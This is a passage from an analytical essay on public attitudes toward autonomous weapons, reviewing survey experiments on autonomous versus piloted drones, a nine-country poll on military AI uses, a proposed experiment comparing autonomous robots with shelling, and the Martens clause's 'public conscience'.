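The odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled when people read that the risks were equal, and rose another tenfold when its risk was slightly lower. The last increase was small enough to be due to chance. Each version had only about 200 readers, so the percentages could easily be off by several points.

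At equal risk, nearly nine in ten participants still wanted a human to choose the target. But they had to pick one drone, so a slight preference counted the same as a strong objection. The large shift in the third row suggests that about half of the participants preferred human control only weakly, not enough to accept even a modest increase in mistakes. Such a weak preference is similar to the small values of $e$, the extra wrong of being killed by an autonomous weapon, that seemed most plausible earlier.

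About a third of people still chose the human pilot when the autonomous drone was much safer. They may believe that a machine should never choose, or they may not have believed the figures. In a separate survey, 300 Americans read the story without any stated risks and estimated, on average, a 55% risk of a mistake for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Someone who weighted guesses like these and the story's figures equally would still think the autonomous drone riskier unless its stated risk was more than 18 percentage points below the piloted drone's.

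Disbelief probably isn't the only reason people object, though. In the same survey, people whose own estimates were about equal for the two drones still tended to prefer the piloted one.

The experiment also equalised only the risk of misidentifying people in one attack. A participant could accept that the two drones were equally accurate over this village and still choose the pilot as a safeguard against hacking or later misuse. The 87% who chose the pilot at equal risk therefore include people with an independent objection, people who feared later harm and people who doubted the figures, and the experiment can't separate them.

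### The reasons people gave

When Rosendorf and colleagues asked people to explain their choice in their own words, most of those who had no risk information and chose the pilot mentioned mistakes. They thought a person would be better at telling civilians from insurgents, or they didn't trust the technology yet. Some raised objections that better software wouldn't resolve. One wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", and others mentioned compassion. Few mentioned responsibility.

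The results differ when people choose reasons from a list instead of writing their own. Among opponents of autonomous weapons in a 2020 Ipsos poll, 66% agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line" and 53% that they would be unaccountable. People may agree with a moral reason they wouldn't have thought of on their own. They may also leave a moral objection out of a written answer because the risk to civilians seems more urgent.

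The experiment tested the effect of responsibility by telling one group that officers would be held accountable if the attack unlawfully killed civilians. This did not significantly change support for the autonomous drone. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but people who thought so were no less likely to choose it. Perhaps they expected someone to be punished in either case, or didn't believe that anyone would be.

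The evidence on dignity is mixed. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the participants answered three more questions: whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether a machine that executes prisoners would violate their dignity more seriously than existing methods. People whose answers showed more concern for dignity were more likely to have chosen the piloted drone, but the link was much weaker when the autonomous drone was safer. The second question is also so similar to the choice between the drones that some correlation was almost guaranteed.

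In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a drone under human control and by one run by a computer program, but 41% thought killing by the program was less ethical. The dignity result is a problem for Sparrow's argument that killing by robot insults the victim if people widely regard it as an insult. Many Americans seem to think something is wrong with killing by robot, but they mostly don't describe the wrong as a loss of dignity.

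The same researchers and Anja Dahlmann later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of mistakes, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Overall support for autonomous weapons was highest in China.

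### Nine countries and six uses of military AI

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in early 2026: China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses involved lethal force, and the six ranged from software that only gives advice to systems that act alone.

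The least popular use in every country was a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The table gives average ratings out of 7 for that system and for software that suggests attacks during combat. The last column gives average agreement, also out of 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| | AI suggests attacks | AI attacks by itself | Machines should never decide |
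|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United States | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Italy | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Removing the human lowered the rating by about 0.2 to 0.65 points in these countries, which isn't much. People who strongly agreed that machines should never decide about life and death still gave a middling score to a machine that does so. One explanation is that the statement was about life and death, whereas the system was described in terms of defence and "enemy units", which could be tanks. Another is that it's easy to agree with a principle before considering what it rules out.

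Jungherr and colleagues measured principled opposition by combining that statement with two others, that autonomous weapons violate ethical norms and that using them is morally unacceptable. This measure had almost no relation to support for the six uses taken together. People who scored one standard deviation higher on principled opposition (roughly the gap between an average person and someone fairly strongly opposed) rated the fully autonomous system about 0.17 points lower on average. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the belief that AI benefits society rated it about 0.74 points higher.

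Everyone rated the same six descriptions, which differed in more than how much a human was involved, so this was not an experiment on human control. None of the descriptions gave casualty figures, so some people may have rated the autonomous system lower because they expected it to kill the wrong people.

### An experiment with ground robots and shelling

No published experiment appears to compare an autonomous ground robot with shelling or bombing. This is a serious gap, because someone could prefer a piloted drone to an autonomous one and still prefer an autonomous robot to artillery. The operator of a piloted drone has far more control over it than a gun crew has over a shell in the air.

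Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) tested a similar question for other weapons in *Too brutal for war*. They showed 1,046 American adults descriptions of military strikes, randomly varying the weapon, expected civilian casualties and effectiveness. Casualties affected support the most, but the weapon mattered even when casualties and effectiveness were the same. People liked cyberattacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often supported a strike with a weapon they liked over a less deadly one with a weapon they disliked. So people can object to a kind of weapon even after reading how many civilians it would kill, though they may not have believed that a nuclear strike would kill as few as the description said.

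A similar experiment could use the earlier example of 20 fighters in a town. Participants would read that the army can attack by shelling, with a guided bomb, with a remotely operated ground robot or with an autonomous one. The expected number of civilian deaths would be 10, 20 or 30, assigned at random so that each method appears with each number. The fighters killed, the chance of success and the danger to the army's own soldiers would stay the same. Participants would rate two attacks and choose one or neither.

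Three comparisons at equal casualties would then answer different questions:

- Autonomous robot against remotely operated robot: how much does human control matter when the machine is the same?
- Remotely operated robot against shelling: do people dislike robots even when a human is in control?
- Autonomous robot against shelling: would people keep the shells if the robot killed no more civilians?

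The choices people make when casualties are unequal would show how many extra deaths they would accept to keep human control. If they split evenly between an autonomous robot expected to kill 10 civilians and a remotely operated one expected to kill 12, they would be valuing human control in that attack at two civilian lives, which matches the value of 0.07 for $e$ calculated earlier.

Some participants would still doubt that the casualties are equal, so the survey should ask how many civilians they expect each method to kill. Half the participants could read about past attacks in which investigators counted the dead and the count matched the forecast, since an investigator's count is harder to doubt than an army's promise. The survey should also ask whether participants fear that the robots will be misused later, which would help separate the safeguard argument from the objection that losing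 human control is wrong in itself.

Four methods and three casualty levels make 12 kinds of attack. If each person rated only one, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in approval between any two would take about 390 people per kind of attack, or roughly 4,700 in all. Asking each person about several pairs would reduce that number. The sample should include people who have lived under shelling, since the nine-country survey had no respondents from Ukraine or any other active war zone, and people who have never been shelled may have a poor idea of what the robots would replace.

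### Intuitions as evidence

If most people in such an experiment still rejected the autonomous robot when casualties were equal, that would be good evidence that they value human control for its own sake, but it wouldn't prove them right. In 1139 a Church council banned the use of crossbows against Christians as "hateful to God", and hardly anyone now thinks a crossbow is worse than a rifle. But the 1868 ban on exploding bullets also came from revulsion at a new weapon, and most people would still defend it.

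An intuition is more convincing if it still seems right after we have a good explanation of where it came from. "Don't give a machine a gun" is sensible advice while machines make bad mistakes, and people may keep following it even when asked to imagine a machine that doesn't. If that explains most of the opposition at equal risk, the intuition is about safety. The willingness to switch drones is no stronger as evidence than the reluctance was. Participants who switched may have been sensibly saving lives, or they may have cared too little about something that is hard to quantify.

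### Public conscience and the Martens clause

Public opposition may also have some legal weight. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, delegates couldn't agree on the status of civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. As a compromise, the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed that people would remain protected by the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience in cases the treaty didn't cover. A version of this provision, known as the Martens clause, appears in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which refers to the "dictates of public conscience".

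Human Rights Watch relied on the clause in its 2012 report. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, it conceded that there was no consensus, but said many people found the idea of machines killing without supervision "shocking and unacceptable" and that states should take this into account. The argument is attractive because treaties can't anticipate every invention and armies fight in the public's name. The clause would also give an independent objection some legal force, because a weapon could offend the public conscience without killing anyone the law protects.

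But lawyers disagree about whether the clause can by itself prohibit a weapon or only confirms that customary law still applies to what treaties don't cover. The International Court of Justice cited it in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, yet couldn't decide whether using them would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. No international court has outlawed a weapon based on the clause alone.

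It's also unclear how to measure the public conscience. Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public*, think the clause gives the public a say on new weapons but warn that polls are easy to bias. If a poll in which 61% of people oppose autonomous weapons counts against them, a poll in which half of Indians support them should presumably count in their favour. Surveys have also found Americans willing to support nuclear strikes that seem effective enough, and few campaigners would accept that result as an expression of the public conscience.

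Carpenter's distinction between conscience and opinion is useful here because conscience should concern what people think is wrong, regardless of what they might accept for some advantage. But even people's moral answers depend on the question. Americans in the nine-country survey averaged 5.15 out of 7 when asked whether using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. When the alternative was a human pilot killing the same people, only 41% called killing by the machine less ethical.

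The second question better tests whether people object to the loss of human control itself. A 41% minority is too large to dismiss, but it is hard to call its view the dictate of the public conscience. Governments could reasonably give that view some weight when the choice is otherwise close, much as they respect people's wishes about the treatment of the dead. It is a much weaker reason to choose shelling that would kill 20 more civilians, particularly since nobody has asked the people who would be shelled which they would prefer.
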